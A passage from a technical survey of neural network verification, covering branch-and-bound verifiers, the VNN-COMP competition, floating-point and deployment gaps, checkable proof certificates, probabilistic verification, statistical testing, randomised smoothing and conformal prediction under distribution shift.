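Branch and bound can be complete because the network is linear once every unit's state is fixed, so an exact answer is available. Mixed-integer solvers work in much the same way. They first let the variable a take any value between 0 and 1, which again gives the bound 1.5 for the max network, and then split into a = 0 and a = 1. The two approaches differ mainly in how they calculate bounds. Solving an exact linear program for each subproblem is slow, so the extension β-CROWN instead adds the conditions created by each split to the bound formula as penalty terms. This lets a graphics processor bound thousands of subproblems at once.

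Other improvements reduce the number of subproblems. The verifier NeuralSAT records impossible combinations of unit states and skips every later subproblem that contains one. Ren and colleagues noticed that the margin almost always grows as a verifier fixes more units. On four of their five test networks, the margin never fell along at least 97% of the paths through the tree of subproblems. Their program therefore fixes several units at a time and then searches for the point at which the margin becomes positive. This reduced the average time on 500 problems by 17% to 30%, but the worst case is still exponential.

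### How far the methods reach

The yearly competition VNN-COMP is the main common test of these tools. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), describes 25 sets of problems and seven ranked tools. α,β-CROWN, which combines the methods above, came first, as it had every year from 2021 to 2024. NeuralSAT came second and PyRAT third. The competition's website, *International Verification of Neural Networks Competition*, lists the next edition for July 2026 in Lisbon.

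The networks of 2025 ranged from about a hundred parameters to 138 million, a wider range than Dolcetti and colleagues reported. The largest is VGG-16, an image classifier, whose problems allow changes to anywhere from one pixel value to all 150,528. Parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty, because changing one pixel value leaves most units in the same state. Time is also limited to six hours for all the problems in a set, so each ACAS Xu problem gets 116 seconds, while some of the original proofs took days.

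Many of the networks are simpler than those in actual use. The vision transformers in the competition have two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters, and they classify only about 60% of ordinary test pictures correctly, even with just ten classes. For an object detector called YOLO, the proposers replaced the main part of the network with a much smaller one. The same team and its collaborators also trained a single larger network to replace a database index made of several networks that pass queries to one another, because verifiers could not conveniently handle the switch between them. A proof about a replacement does not apply to the original. Proposers of several image sets instead made these sets harder by removing the problems that a simple version of CROWN already solves, so a tool's success rate on them is lower than it would be on randomly chosen pictures.

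Some of the problems partly address the objection from perception. In one, a generator network draws camera pictures of a vehicle at a requested distance. The verifier must prove that a second network, given the picture, estimates nearly the same distance. The combined network has five inputs, the distance and four numbers that vary the surroundings, so engineers can state the property in metres rather than pixels. A similar problem joins a generator to the controller of a taxiing aircraft. In both cases, the proof covers only the pictures that the generator can draw, and no verifier can determine whether these include every real scene.

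A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer, loses 150 for a wrong one, and gets nothing for "unknown", so guessing gains points on average if more than 15 in 16 guesses are right. SobolBox, which came seventh, searches for counterexamples by sampling and can return "holds" when it finds none. Its own description calls such answers "high-confidence but unsound". When tools disagree, the organisers accept "violated" only if the tool supplies a counterexample that works when they run the network on it. Two sets of problems with known answers guard against mistakes that all the tools share. In one, based on SoundnessBench, every property is false. The other contains 100 logic puzzles, half of them solvable, that have been turned into networks.

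Memory, like time, limits which networks can be verified. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tried two ways of spreading the work over two graphics processors. The first splits every matrix between the processors. It reduced peak memory per processor from 26,826 to 13,513 megabytes on a very wide network, but on deeper networks it needs the interval bounds that caused the errors above. The second also stores half of each matrix on each processor, but assembles the whole matrix only when a calculation needs it. It gave exactly the same bounds as a single processor and reduced peak memory by 34% to 39% on wide networks.

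Neither saving carries over to branch and bound. For one network that classifies digits, the weights take up 1.5 megabytes, while the adjustable slopes for thousands of subproblems take up about 1.5 gigabytes. With the second method, each of the two processors needed 1,541 megabytes, slightly more than the 1,537 that one processor needed alone. The experiments used at most two processors. Vorobyov and Ilyushin conclude that future work should divide the slopes among processors.

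*NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) extends verification to video classifiers, networks that work on graphs such as power grids, and fairness properties. It represents a set of values as a star set, which consists of a central point, a list of directions and linear limits on how far one may move in each direction. Star sets can describe pictures, videos and uncertain weights, which makes it easier to add new kinds of network. For problems that are too large to verify this way, NNV3 can also run the network on samples and return a probabilistic guarantee, which is a different kind of claim from a proof.

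### Where a valid proof can fail

Most of these calculations treat the network as a function on exact real numbers, but computers round, so even the max network can violate a proven property. In exact arithmetic, y is never below x₁. Ordinary double precision rounds to the nearest available number and settles ties in favour of an even last digit. If x₁ = 0.5 + 2^−53 and x₂ = 2^−54, the difference x₁ − x₂ is 0.5 + 2^−54, which lies halfway between two available numbers and is rounded to 0.5. Adding x₂ gives the same halfway value, which is again rounded to 0.5. The program therefore returns 0.5, which is slightly less than x₁.

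An error of about 10^−16 is usually harmless, but a classifier compares numbers, and a tiny error can reverse a close comparison. Szász and colleagues deliberately built networks in which such errors matter, and these networks deceived every verifier they tested. The problem also occurs without a planted fault. Jia and Rinard (2020), cited in *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026), exploited rounding errors to refute claims of robustness. One remedy is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the calculated range still contains the true one. PyRAT's developers state that their tool preserves soundness under floating-point arithmetic. To cover the deployed network, the range must also allow for the rounding in that network, in whatever order the hardware adds the numbers.

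Engineers often round the weights themselves to save memory. NNV3 can treat each weight as a small interval, so that one proof covers every network whose weights lie within those intervals. Tumlin and colleagues tested this on 100 pictures of digits, changing the weights of one layer at a time. With changes of up to 0.2% of the layer's weight range, which corresponds to rounding to 8 bits, NNV3 proved the classification safe for 69 pictures, compared with 13 for an earlier method. The answer for the other pictures is unknown. The method does not yet model the rounded arithmetic that such compressed networks normally use, so this too is a proof about a mathematical function, though one closer to the deployed program.

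The network may also change before it reaches the verifier. Engineers typically train it in one program, export it to a file and run it in another program. George and colleagues list mistakes that can occur during these steps, such as padding the edges of an image differently, putting dimensions in the wrong order, or exporting only the operations recorded in one run. The verifier's proof may then be correct but apply to a different network from the one in use.

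*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac et al., 2025) notes that bugs have also made some verifiers unsound. Testing verifiers on problems with known answers can expose such bugs but cannot show that none remain.

### Proofs that a separate program can check

A certificate lets us accept a result without trusting the verifier. For "violated", the certificate is the counterexample. For "holds", the verifier Marabou can produce a proof tree listing every split it made and why each case is impossible. For the max network, the tree has one split and two cases. In the case where x₁ ≥ x₂, a checker receives three facts: y = h₁ + x₂, h₁ = x₁ − x₂ and x₁ ≤ 1. Adding them gives y ≤ 1, which contradicts y > 1. The checker only needs to add inequalities and confirm that the splits cover every case, so it can be far simpler than the verifier.

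The proof tree may grow exponentially with the number of units, and the verifier has to switch off some of its shortcuts because the proof format cannot express them. Elboher and colleagues propose proving the property for a smaller network instead. Their method merges units with similar ranges and replaces fixed constants with intervals wide enough to cover the resulting error. One part of the certificate proves that every output of the original network lies within the range given by the smaller network, and the other proves that this range satisfies the property. They have not yet reported measurements for this design. Its benefit depends on how far a network can shrink before the intervals become too wide to prove anything.

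TorchLean addresses the gap between the verified network and the one that runs. It is built on Lean, a programming language in which people can also write mathematical proofs, and a small core program checks every step. TorchLean represents a network as a graph of basic operations, each with a formal definition. The same graph can stand for a function on real numbers, a calculation with 32-bit floating-point numbers, or a calculation with intervals. Engineers can therefore train, run and verify the same graph without informally translating between separate versions. Outside verifiers can supply bounds, but TorchLean treats them as untrusted, so Lean checks that the bounds follow from the graph's definition.

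This care reduces the number of properties proved and slows computation. On 30 digit-classification problems, an implementation of α-CROWN outside Lean proved 13 properties, while the checks in Lean confirmed 6 with linear bounds and none with intervals alone. In another experiment, one stage of a search for a safe controller took about 0.015 seconds in ordinary Python and about 1,212 seconds under Lean's exact model of 32-bit arithmetic, about 80,000 times as long.

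TorchLean also relies on some assumptions. For the 30 problems, the checker ran on Lean's fast floating-point numbers, which Lean's core cannot reason about. The programs that run on graphics processors are also external, and engineers can test whether they match the formal definitions but have not proved that they do. George and colleagues state these assumptions explicitly, which is better than the usual practice of leaving them unwritten, but a guarantee for the physical computer still depends on them.

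### Machine-checked proofs about training

Lean can also check claims about the procedure that produces a network. Tristan, Tassarotti and colleagues (2020), in *Verification of ML Systems via Reparameterization*, proved such a claim for decision stumps, which are rules that compare one number with a threshold. Imagine a brake that should act whenever an obstacle is nearer than some unknown distance t. A simple learner looks at n labelled examples and takes the largest distance labelled "brake" as its threshold. It then errs only on distances between its own threshold and t. If this range has a probability above ε, all n examples must have missed a region of probability at least ε just below t. The chance of that is at most

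(1 − ε)^n

With 299 examples, the learner's error is therefore at most 1% in at least 95% of training runs, whatever the distribution of distances. Researchers call this kind of guarantee "probably approximately correct", or PAC. It holds only if the examples are independent and come from the same distribution as the inputs the learner receives in use.

Tristan and colleagues found errors and many missing details in several published explanations of this argument, even though it looks too simple to need a machine-checked proof. One such error is to choose a region with a probability of exactly ε, which may not exist if a single distance, such as the sensor's maximum reading, has a large probability.

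Randomness makes these proofs awkward in Lean, whose functions must always return the same result for the same input. Tristan and colleagues solve this by drawing all the random numbers in advance. A translator they wrote automatically turns a random program into an ordinary function of a list of numbers between 0 and 1. They first had to add about 2,500 lines of basic probability theory to Lean. Their second example is a statistical test for unfair decisions. They proved that the test's model of a fair process satisfies the chosen definition of fairness, under which one group's success rate is at least 80% of the other's. Whether a particular company's decisions are fair still depends on the data.

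Both examples are much simpler than training a deep network. For deep networks, TorchLean includes a proof that backpropagation, which determines how to adjust each weight during training, computes the true derivative for supported operations in exact arithmetic. The proof rules out one source of faulty training code but does not bound how often the trained network will be wrong.

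## Correctness as a limit on the probability of failure

A logical property makes no distinction between a network with one bad input in a trillion and a network that fails half the time. The quantitative version separates them by adding a distribution D over the inputs and a limit δ. The network f is then correct if

Pr(ψ(x, f(x)) is false) ≤ δ, with x drawn from D

The left-hand side is the violation probability. Even when δ is zero, the condition is slightly weaker than the logical property. For example, if x₁ and x₂ are uniform between 0 and 1, the max network satisfies y < 1 with probability 1. The input (1, 0) violates y < 1, but single points and edges have probability zero under a continuous distribution.

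### The argument for allowing exceptions

Mangal, Nori and Orso hypothesize in *Checking Probabilistic Properties of Neural Networks via Symbolic Methods and Sampling* that global properties of networks should be probabilistic. One reason is that some inputs occur far more often than others, so a network that lacks robustness only at very unlikely inputs may reasonably count as robust. They add that training is itself random, so a trained network is highly unlikely to behave correctly on every input. This second reason is weaker because randomness in training is distinct from randomness in the inputs. It gives engineers reason to expect exceptions but doesn't indicate how often they will come up in use.

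The same team gives a definition in Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), *Robustness of Neural Networks*. A network is probabilistically robust if

Pr(‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ k‖x − x′‖ given that ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

where x and x′ are independent draws from D, and f returns numbers, such as class probabilities, instead of a bare class. Among pairs of inputs that are close together, all but a fraction δ must get outputs that differ by at most k times the distance between the inputs. The definition covers the whole input space, as global robustness does, but a useful detector can satisfy it, because pairs on either side of the boundary between classes may be rare.

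Close pairs are also rare when the network has many inputs. If every input value is uniform between 0 and 1 and the network has two inputs, two independent draws agree to within 0.1 on both values about 3.6% of the time. With ten values this falls to about 6 pairs in 100 million, and a picture has over a million values. A more practical approach is to draw one input from D and add random noise to it. *PROVEN* (2018), an early method of this kind, calculates how much noise a network tolerates. It reports that when 99.99% of the noise had to leave the answer unchanged, the certified amount was up to 78.9% larger than in the worst-case analysis for small networks and up to 32.8% larger for large ones. *PROVEN* calls the 99.99% a confidence level, but it is a share of the noise, not the reliability of a test.

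Mangal and colleagues restrict their definition to settings without an adversary, and this restriction is necessary. Suppose only one picture in a billion under D makes the detector miss an obstacle. An attacker who finds such a picture can print it on a sign, so that the car encounters it on every approach. Replacing D with a distribution that describes the attacker does not solve this, because the attacker chooses that distribution after studying the network. The limit would have to hold for every distribution on X. The highest violation probability over all these distributions is 1 if X contains a counterexample and 0 if it does not, so such a limit is equivalent to the logical property.

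### Adding up proved cells

The simplest way to measure a violation probability is to draw inputs from D and count the failures, but this gives an estimate with a sampling error. A verifier can avoid that error by dividing the input space into cells and calculating bounds on the output in each one. Some cells then turn out to be entirely safe and others entirely unsafe. If L is the total probability of the safe cells and V that of the unsafe cells, then

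L ≤ Pr(property holds) ≤ 1 − V

The undecided cells account for the gap between the two bounds.

Take the max network with uniform inputs and the property y ≤ 0.9. The property is false for some inputs, such as (1, 0), but it holds whenever both inputs are at most 0.9, which has probability 0.9² = 0.81. If the verifier can find the exact maximum and minimum in each cell, a regular grid gives these results:

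| Side of a cell | Cells | Safe | Unsafe | Proved range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 to 1 |
| 0.25 | 16 | 9 | 0 | 0.563 to 1 |
| 0.125 | 64 | 49 | 0 | 0.766 to 1 |
| 0.0625 | 256 | 196 | 31 | 0.766 to 0.879 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 81 | 19 | exactly 0.81 |

Cells of side 0.1 give the exact answer only because their edges fall on 0.9. In the 19 unsafe cells, y equals 0.9 only on an edge, which has probability zero. Repeated halving never puts an edge at 0.9, so some cells always remain undecided. This often does not matter, since a specification that requires a probability of at least 0.75, for example, can be proved with the 64 cells of side 0.125. But if the required minimum is exactly 0.81, the halving never ends.

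Looser bounds within the cells give a wider but still valid range. Interval bound propagation on the 100 cells of side 0.1 proves only that the probability lies between 0.72 and 0.90.

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) turns this into a practical algorithm. The algorithm applies branch and bound to the inputs, taking the undecided cells with the highest probability first, and adds each decided cell to L or V. It can also compare several probabilities, as the 80% rule for fair decisions requires. On a set of problems about the ACAS Xu networks, it took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier tool.

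The cells are boxes because the probability of a box is easy to calculate for many distributions. If the inputs are independent, it is the product of each input's probability of falling within its side of the box. The algorithm handles correlated Gaussian inputs by placing an extra linear layer in front of the network. Boetius and colleagues prove that the bounds are sound and that the algorithm eventually settles any question that is not an exact tie like the one at 0.81, but their proof does not cover rounding errors. They contrast sound methods with "probably sound" ones, whose results can be wrong with a small stated probability. *BaB-prob* (2025) splits on the inputs to individual units instead of those to the network.

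### Choosing the cells well

A regular grid wastes effort far from the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, use samples to decide where to cut. They assume Gaussian inputs and call their cells probabilistic hulls. For independent inputs with means μᵢ and standard deviations σᵢ, a hull H that extends from aᵢ to bᵢ in each input has the probability

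Pr(H) = ∏ᵢ ½ [erf((bᵢ − μᵢ)/(√2 σᵢ)) − erf((aᵢ − μᵢ)/(√2 σᵢ))]

where erf is the standard error function. The method works as follows:

1. Start with one undecided hull that contains more than 99.999% of the probability.
2. Take the undecided hull with the highest probability and run the network on sample inputs from it.
3. If both safe and unsafe outputs occur, favour samples whose outputs lie close to the boundary.
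4. Fit a regression tree to the samples. The tree is a series of questions such as "is the third input above 0.2?", and its answers divide the hull into smaller ones.
5. Check each new hull with CROWN, and file it as safe, unsafe or undecided.
6. Stop when the undecided hulls have a total probability below a chosen threshold.

The method uses the samples only to guide where to cut, and it proves the bounds with CROWN. A misleading sample can therefore slow the method down but cannot make the bounds false.

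Li and colleagues tested their method on nine ACAS Xu networks. As they describe it, their property requires that the network not choose "clear of conflict", whereas φ₂ requires only that this advisory not have the worst score. The gap between the bounds was 0.015 to 0.076, compared with 0.046 to 0.120 for ProbStar, which works only on ReLU networks. Without parallel computing, their method took 2 to 30 minutes per network and ProbStar took 22 to 112. A basic branch-and-bound method finished none of the nine within two hours.

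These comparisons make the new method look somewhat better than it is. The basic method always halves a cell along its longest side, which Boetius and colleagues found less effective in practice than their preferred rule. Li and colleagues also chose their settings by trying 250 combinations on one of the nine networks, and that network had the narrowest gap. ProbStar's upper bound was tighter on eight networks, so an engineer who trusts both tools should combine their results.

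The ranges are more useful for rejecting a network than for approving one. For network 3-1, the property holds with a probability between 0.923 and 0.972. The violation probability is therefore at least 2.8%, which proves that the network fails a limit of 1 in 1,000. The ranges don't prove that any of the networks meets that limit, because even the best lower bound, 0.985, allows a violation probability of up to 1.5%.

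More inputs make the problem much harder. In four tests on two rocket-landing controllers, each with nine inputs and only 100 hidden units, the gap was between 0.08 and 0.65, compared with 0.36 to 0.83 for ProbStar. A gap of 0.65 leaves the probability of failure almost entirely unknown. For these experiments, Li and colleagues used a weaker stopping rule, which ends the search when each undecided hull is small, even though many small hulls could add up to a large total. They also found that a hull that barely touches the boundary may need many cuts, and that the number of cells still grows exponentially as inputs are added.

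### Model, property and distribution in one calculation

Weighted model integration cuts the input space where the network's own formula changes. Morettin, Passerini and Sebastiani (2024), in *Probabilistic ML Verification via Weighted Model Integration*, describe the network and the property by a single logical formula Δ, and the distribution by a weight function w. They then calculate

WMI(Δ, w) = Σ_μ ∫_μ w(x) dx

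Each μ is a region in which every condition in Δ is consistently true or consistently false. For the max network there are two regions that satisfy y ≤ 0.9, one with x₁ ≥ x₂ and one with x₁ < x₂. Under uniform inputs w = 1, and each region contributes

∫₀^0.9 x dx = 0.405

The total is 0.81, from two triangles instead of 100 squares. To change the distribution, we only have to change w. If w = 4x₁x₂, so that both inputs tend to be large, each triangle contributes about 0.328 and the probability falls to about 0.656.

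A specification in this framework has a precondition R_I, a postcondition R_O and a threshold k. The system S meets it if Pr(R_O | R_I, S) ≥ k, and this probability is a ratio of two such integrals:

WMI(R_I ∧ R_O, w) / WMI(R_I, w)

Decision trees, ReLU networks and ordinary code fit into the same formula, so a verifier can analyse them together. Morettin, Passerini and Sebastiani's earlier paper, *Towards a Unified Framework for Probabilistic Verification of AI Systems*, gives the example of a security camera that controls a gate. One network predicts whether a person is authorised, another estimates the person's distance, and a simple rule determines whether the gate unlocks. The formula encodes the logic of all three, while the weights represent the camera's noise and the people who approach.

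Morettin and colleagues used the method to check several properties of a small network that predicts from working hours, experience and hourly wage whether someone earns more than $35,000 a year. The network was right about 90% of the time, whether they trained it on fair data or on data in which women tended to have lower wages, but the checks found a problem in each case that accuracy alone would not have revealed. After training on the fair data, the network violated monotonicity in the hourly wage in about 20% of cases under a uniform distribution. The network trained on the biased data satisfied monotonicity, but the gap between its approval rates for women and men grew as its accuracy improved, even though gender was not among its inputs.

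Another experiment shows how much the logical and probabilistic definitions can differ. Morettin and colleagues calculated the probability that a network changes its answer within a distance of 0.2 from each of 100 test points. The answer never changed for 72 points, changed with a probability below 10% for 16, and changed with a higher probability for the other 12. A verifier of local robustness would reject all 28 points where the answer changed, while a 10% limit on the probability of a change would reject only 12.

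This network had three inputs and 96 hidden units, yet the 12 hardest cases averaged 46 minutes even with the best shortcut tested. The number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of units, and integrating over even one region becomes difficult as the number of inputs grows. Using boxes avoids the difficult integrals, but a verifier may need a great many to fit a slanted boundary.

### Why counting is harder than finding

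These methods need so much computation because the underlying problem is hard. A logical verifier has to find one unsafe input or prove that none exists, while computing an exact violation probability requires the total probability of all unsafe inputs. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) studies the simplest case, in which the inputs lie on a finite grid and all count equally. It defines the violation rate as the fraction of inputs in X that are unsafe. In its small worked example, 8,951 of 10,201 grid points are unsafe, a rate of 87.7%.

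Counting a network's unsafe inputs is #P-complete. The class #P contains the problems of counting the solutions to puzzles whose solutions are easy to check, and a #P-complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in the class. The proof reuses the translation of 3-SAT puzzles into networks that was used to prove ordinary verification NP-complete. In that translation, each solution of the puzzle corresponds to exactly one unsafe input, so a fast method for counting unsafe inputs would also count the puzzle's solutions quickly. The count also shows whether the puzzle has any solution, and deciding that alone is already NP-complete.

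This result concerns the worst case, as in ordinary verification, but exact counting is also slow in practice. Marzari and colleagues needed more than three hours for each of three networks with two inputs and 64 hidden units. With five inputs, the count did not finish within 24 hours. It is often better to compute proven bounds on the probability, since a verifier can stop as soon as both bounds lie on the same side of the limit.

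### Who supplies the distribution

A violation rate over a grid is a frequency of failure only if all grid points are equally likely in use. For one ACAS Xu network, a randomised version of the count put the share of the volume of X that violates φ₂ between 2.35% and 5.22%. Real encounters between aircraft are not spread evenly over all distances, angles and speeds, so the share of them that violate φ₂ could be much higher or lower.

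Morettin and colleagues propose that the developer model the system, including its internal randomness, and that an outside verifier, such as a regulator, supply the property and the distribution of the environment. This prevents a developer from choosing a distribution that makes the product look safe. It does not give the regulator a way to find the right distribution, and the framework assumes that the regulator's model is accurate. Mangal and colleagues note that the distribution is typically unknown but that engineers can approximate it from data. In their 2019 paper they also suggest using a standard distribution if the real one is unknown. That may be informative for a network with a few physical inputs, but not for one that takes images, because most images drawn from a standard distribution would be noise.

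A distribution fitted to data is itself a learned component, and it is least reliable for the rare, extreme values that matter most for safety. Under a Gaussian distribution, a value more than six standard deviations from the mean occurs about twice in a billion draws. If we know only the mean and standard deviation, the probability of such a value could be as high as 1 in 36. A proof that unsafe inputs begin six standard deviations from the mean can therefore be consistent with very different failure rates, and ordinary amounts of data will not contain enough extreme values to decide between them.

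A component that meets a limit on the probability of failure may exceed it when the mix of situations changes, even if each situation is described correctly. Detector Q misses an obstacle in 1 of 100,000 approaches on a road where obstacles appear in 1% of approaches, and in 3 of 100,000 on a road where they appear in 3%. If the limit is 2 in 100,000, the detector is correct only on the first road.

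One remedy is to state the limit per obstacle instead of per approach. Q's miss rate of 0.1% then stays the same on both roads, provided that the obstacles look alike. Another is to require the limit to hold for a class of distributions. If no set of inputs is more than c times as likely in use as under D, the violation probability is at most c times the one proved for D. Moving from 1% to 3% obstacles gives c = 3, which yields exactly the 3 in 100,000. Verifiers that work with cells can also try other distributions with little extra computation, because the proof that a cell is safe does not depend on D and only the weights have to be recalculated. None of this helps with situations to which D assigns no probability. If snow occurs in use but not in D, no finite c satisfies the condition.

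## What samples and tests can establish

To calculate a violation probability, engineers need a stated distribution and a network small enough to analyse. They can do without both if they draw inputs from the actual operating conditions and count the failures. The price is that a sample can mislead, so the resulting claim contains two probabilities:

Pr_S( Pr_x(f fails on x) ≤ U(S) ) ≥ 1 − α

Here S is the random sample and U(S) is the bound engineers calculate from it. The inner probability is the failure rate on new inputs, and 1 − α is the confidence level. If U(S) equals δ, engineers report "the failure rate is at most δ, with confidence 1 − α".

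### The zero-failure rule

Suppose a detector misses more than a fraction δ of obstacles. The chance that it gets through n independent obstacles without a miss is then less than (1 − δ)ⁿ. If engineers approve only detectors with no misses, they keep the chance of approving a bad one below α by choosing

n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − δ)

Testers need 1,497 obstacle trials without a miss to show with 95% confidence that a detector misses at most 0.2% of obstacles. For a small maximum miss rate δ, the number of trials needed is close to 3/δ, which statisticians call the rule of three. If an obstacle is present in 1% of approaches, collecting 1,497 obstacle trials takes about 150,000 approaches.

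A good detector can easily fail this test. Detector Q misses 0.1% of obstacles, half the permitted rate, but its chance of passing is 0.999^1,497, or about 22%. A longer test with about 8,480 trials and up to ten misses allowed raises that chance to about 77% and still gives 95% confidence. Engineers have to fix the permitted number of misses in advance, because extending a test after each miss until the result looks acceptable invalidates the stated confidence.

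The 95% is not the probability that an approved detector meets the limit. If a manufacturer submits 1,000 versions that each miss 0.3% of obstacles, about 11 will pass by luck, and none of those 11 will meet the limit.

The rule also assumes independent trials. Successive video frames of one pedestrian are not independent, because a detector that misses her in one frame will probably miss her in the next. A common correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of frames per obstacle and ρ is their correlation. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this approximation to tests of language models. With 25 frames per obstacle and a correlation of 0.1, 1,497 frames are equivalent to about 440 independent trials, which support a weaker limit of 0.68%.

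Finally, someone has to determine the right answer in each trial. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) discusses a monitor that can interrupt a self-driving car's plan. If the monitor lets the car continue, later data can show whether that was safe. If it brakes, a safe outcome does not prove that braking was necessary, so analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, and errors in that reconstruction make the count of needless stops less reliable.

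### Randomised smoothing

Sampling can also support a claim about every input in a region. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any classifier f and build a second one, g, which returns the class that f is most likely to give after someone adds random noise to the picture:

g(x) = the class c with the highest Pr(f(x + η) = c), where η ~ N(0, σ²I)

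Let p_A be the probability of the most likely class under noise, and p_B that of the runner-up. Then g returns the same class for every change to the picture whose Euclidean length is below

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The reason is that a small change to the picture moves the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds overlap heavily. Cohen and colleagues prove that the least favourable f has a flat boundary at right angles to the change. With two classes, a change of length d then reduces p_A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ), which stays above one half as long as d is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

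Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a large network, so the certification program estimates it:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies of the picture and note the most common class.
2. Run f on 100,000 new noisy copies and count how often that class occurs.
3. Calculate a lower bound on p_A with confidence 1 − α.
4. If the bound exceeds one half, return the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

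With probability at least 1 − α over the random noise, any class and radius the program returns are correct, meaning that g gives that class for every change to the input shorter than the radius. Sampling thus establishes a logical property of infinitely many inputs with statistical confidence.

If all n copies get the same class, the lower bound on p_A is α^(1/n), as in the zero-failure rule. This limits the radius that can be certified, even if f returns the same class everywhere and the true radius is infinite. With α at 0.1%, 100,000 identical answers certify a radius of about 3.81σ, and a million certify only 4.35σ.

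The method makes no assumptions about f, so it works on networks far too large for exact solvers. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified the right class within a radius of 0.5 for 49% of pictures, using a smoothed classifier that was right on 67% of unaltered ones. At a radius of 3, they certified 12% of pictures, using a classifier that was right on 44% of unaltered ones. A radius of 1 allows a change of 255 levels to one pixel or 8 levels to each of 1,000 pixels. Certifying one picture took 110 seconds. Each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being false, so 500 certificates would include at most 0.5 false ones on average.

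The certificate applies to g, which takes more computation than f because even an ordinary prediction requires many runs of f. With 100 noisy copies, a prediction took 0.15 seconds, during which a car at 30 metres per second travels 4.5 metres. The program also abstained on 12% of pictures, and an automatic brake needs a defined response for those cases. As with any robustness property, the certified class may be wrong for some pictures within the radius.

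### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability. Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026), in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, describe the usual version:

1. Collect n labelled examples that played no part in training.
2. Give each example a score that is higher the worse its true label fits the model's output.
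3. Let q be the ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉-th smallest score, or infinity if there are too few scores.
4. For a new input x, return the set C(x) of all labels whose score is at most q.

The guarantee is

Pr(y ∈ C(x)) ≥ 1 − α

The guarantee holds if the new example and the n old ones are exchangeable, which means that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Without ties, the new score is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to n + 1, so it falls within the lowest ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉ ranks with probability at least 1 − α. Ties can only raise this probability. The argument does not depend on the quality of the model, but a poor model produces larger sets, such as "obstacle or clear", which do not help decide whether to brake.

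This guarantee is an average over all cases. With obstacles in 1% of approaches, detector N's constant answer of "clear" would satisfy a 99% guarantee. A guarantee for each case would require

Pr(y ∈ C(x) | x) ≥ 1 − α for every x

Zhou and colleagues explain that this is generally impossible to achieve exactly with finite data unless we make strong assumptions or accept trivially large sets. The same road image almost never occurs twice, so the data give no error rate for it.

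A workable compromise is a separate guarantee for each of several groups. For the brake, engineers can calibrate on obstacle pictures alone, and the same ranking argument then limits the share of obstacles missed. A limit of 0.1% requires at least 999 obstacle pictures. With only 500, step 3 needs the 501st smallest score, which doesn't exist, so the threshold becomes infinite, every set includes "obstacle", and the car always brakes.

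The guarantee is also an average over calibration samples. With 999 examples and α at 1%, the threshold is the 990th smallest score, but the true error rate at this threshold exceeds 1% for about 46% of samples. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a stricter, two-level version that limits the error rate with a stated confidence. This version requires independent examples from one distribution. For 95% confidence, engineers would use the 995th smallest score. With 299 examples, they would have to use the largest score, which amounts to the zero-failure rule.

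### When the inputs change

When the first snow falls, the new pictures no longer resemble the calibration pictures, so exchangeability fails. If only the inputs change, and the engineers know how much more likely each input has become, they can restore the guarantee by weighting the calibration scores by that ratio. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) notes that this method requires an estimate of the ratio between the new and old input densities. That may be feasible for a machine with a few sensors, but for camera images it means estimating how probable each picture is, which is harder than recognising an obstacle.

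A cruder method needs only a limit on the size of the shift. Suppose that no event's probability differs by more than ρ between calibration and use. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves that the guarantee then weakens by at most ρ:

Pr(y ∈ C(x)) ≥ 1 − α − ρ

If obstacles go from appearing in 1% of approaches to 3% and nothing else changes, ρ is 2% and a 99% guarantee becomes a 97% one. That loss is tolerable for ordinary predictions but not for rare failures. If the permitted error rate is 0.1%, a ρ of 1% raises the proven limit to 1.1%, eleven times as high.

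Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, study the case in which engineers have new images but no labels for them. They use the classifier's predictions as labels, and derive a lower bound on coverage from the classifier's loss on the old data and a limit on how far the images in each class have shifted. On three datasets of small images, their method reduced the drop in coverage but produced larger prediction sets.

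Zhou and colleagues avoid any assumption about the shift by collecting a small labelled sample from the new conditions. They use part of it to train a second model that predicts where the original model will fail, and the rest to calibrate the two models together. The average guarantee then holds however large the shift was, because the calibration examples come from the new conditions. But it cannot cover the first snowfall, because engineers must first collect and label pictures of snow.

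Using the guarantee can itself cause a distribution shift. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* considers robots that keep safety margins calculated from past prediction errors. Changing the margins changes how the robots move, which in turn changes the errors that the margins were meant to cover. The remedy is to allow in advance for how much the errors can change.

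### Failures too rare to test for

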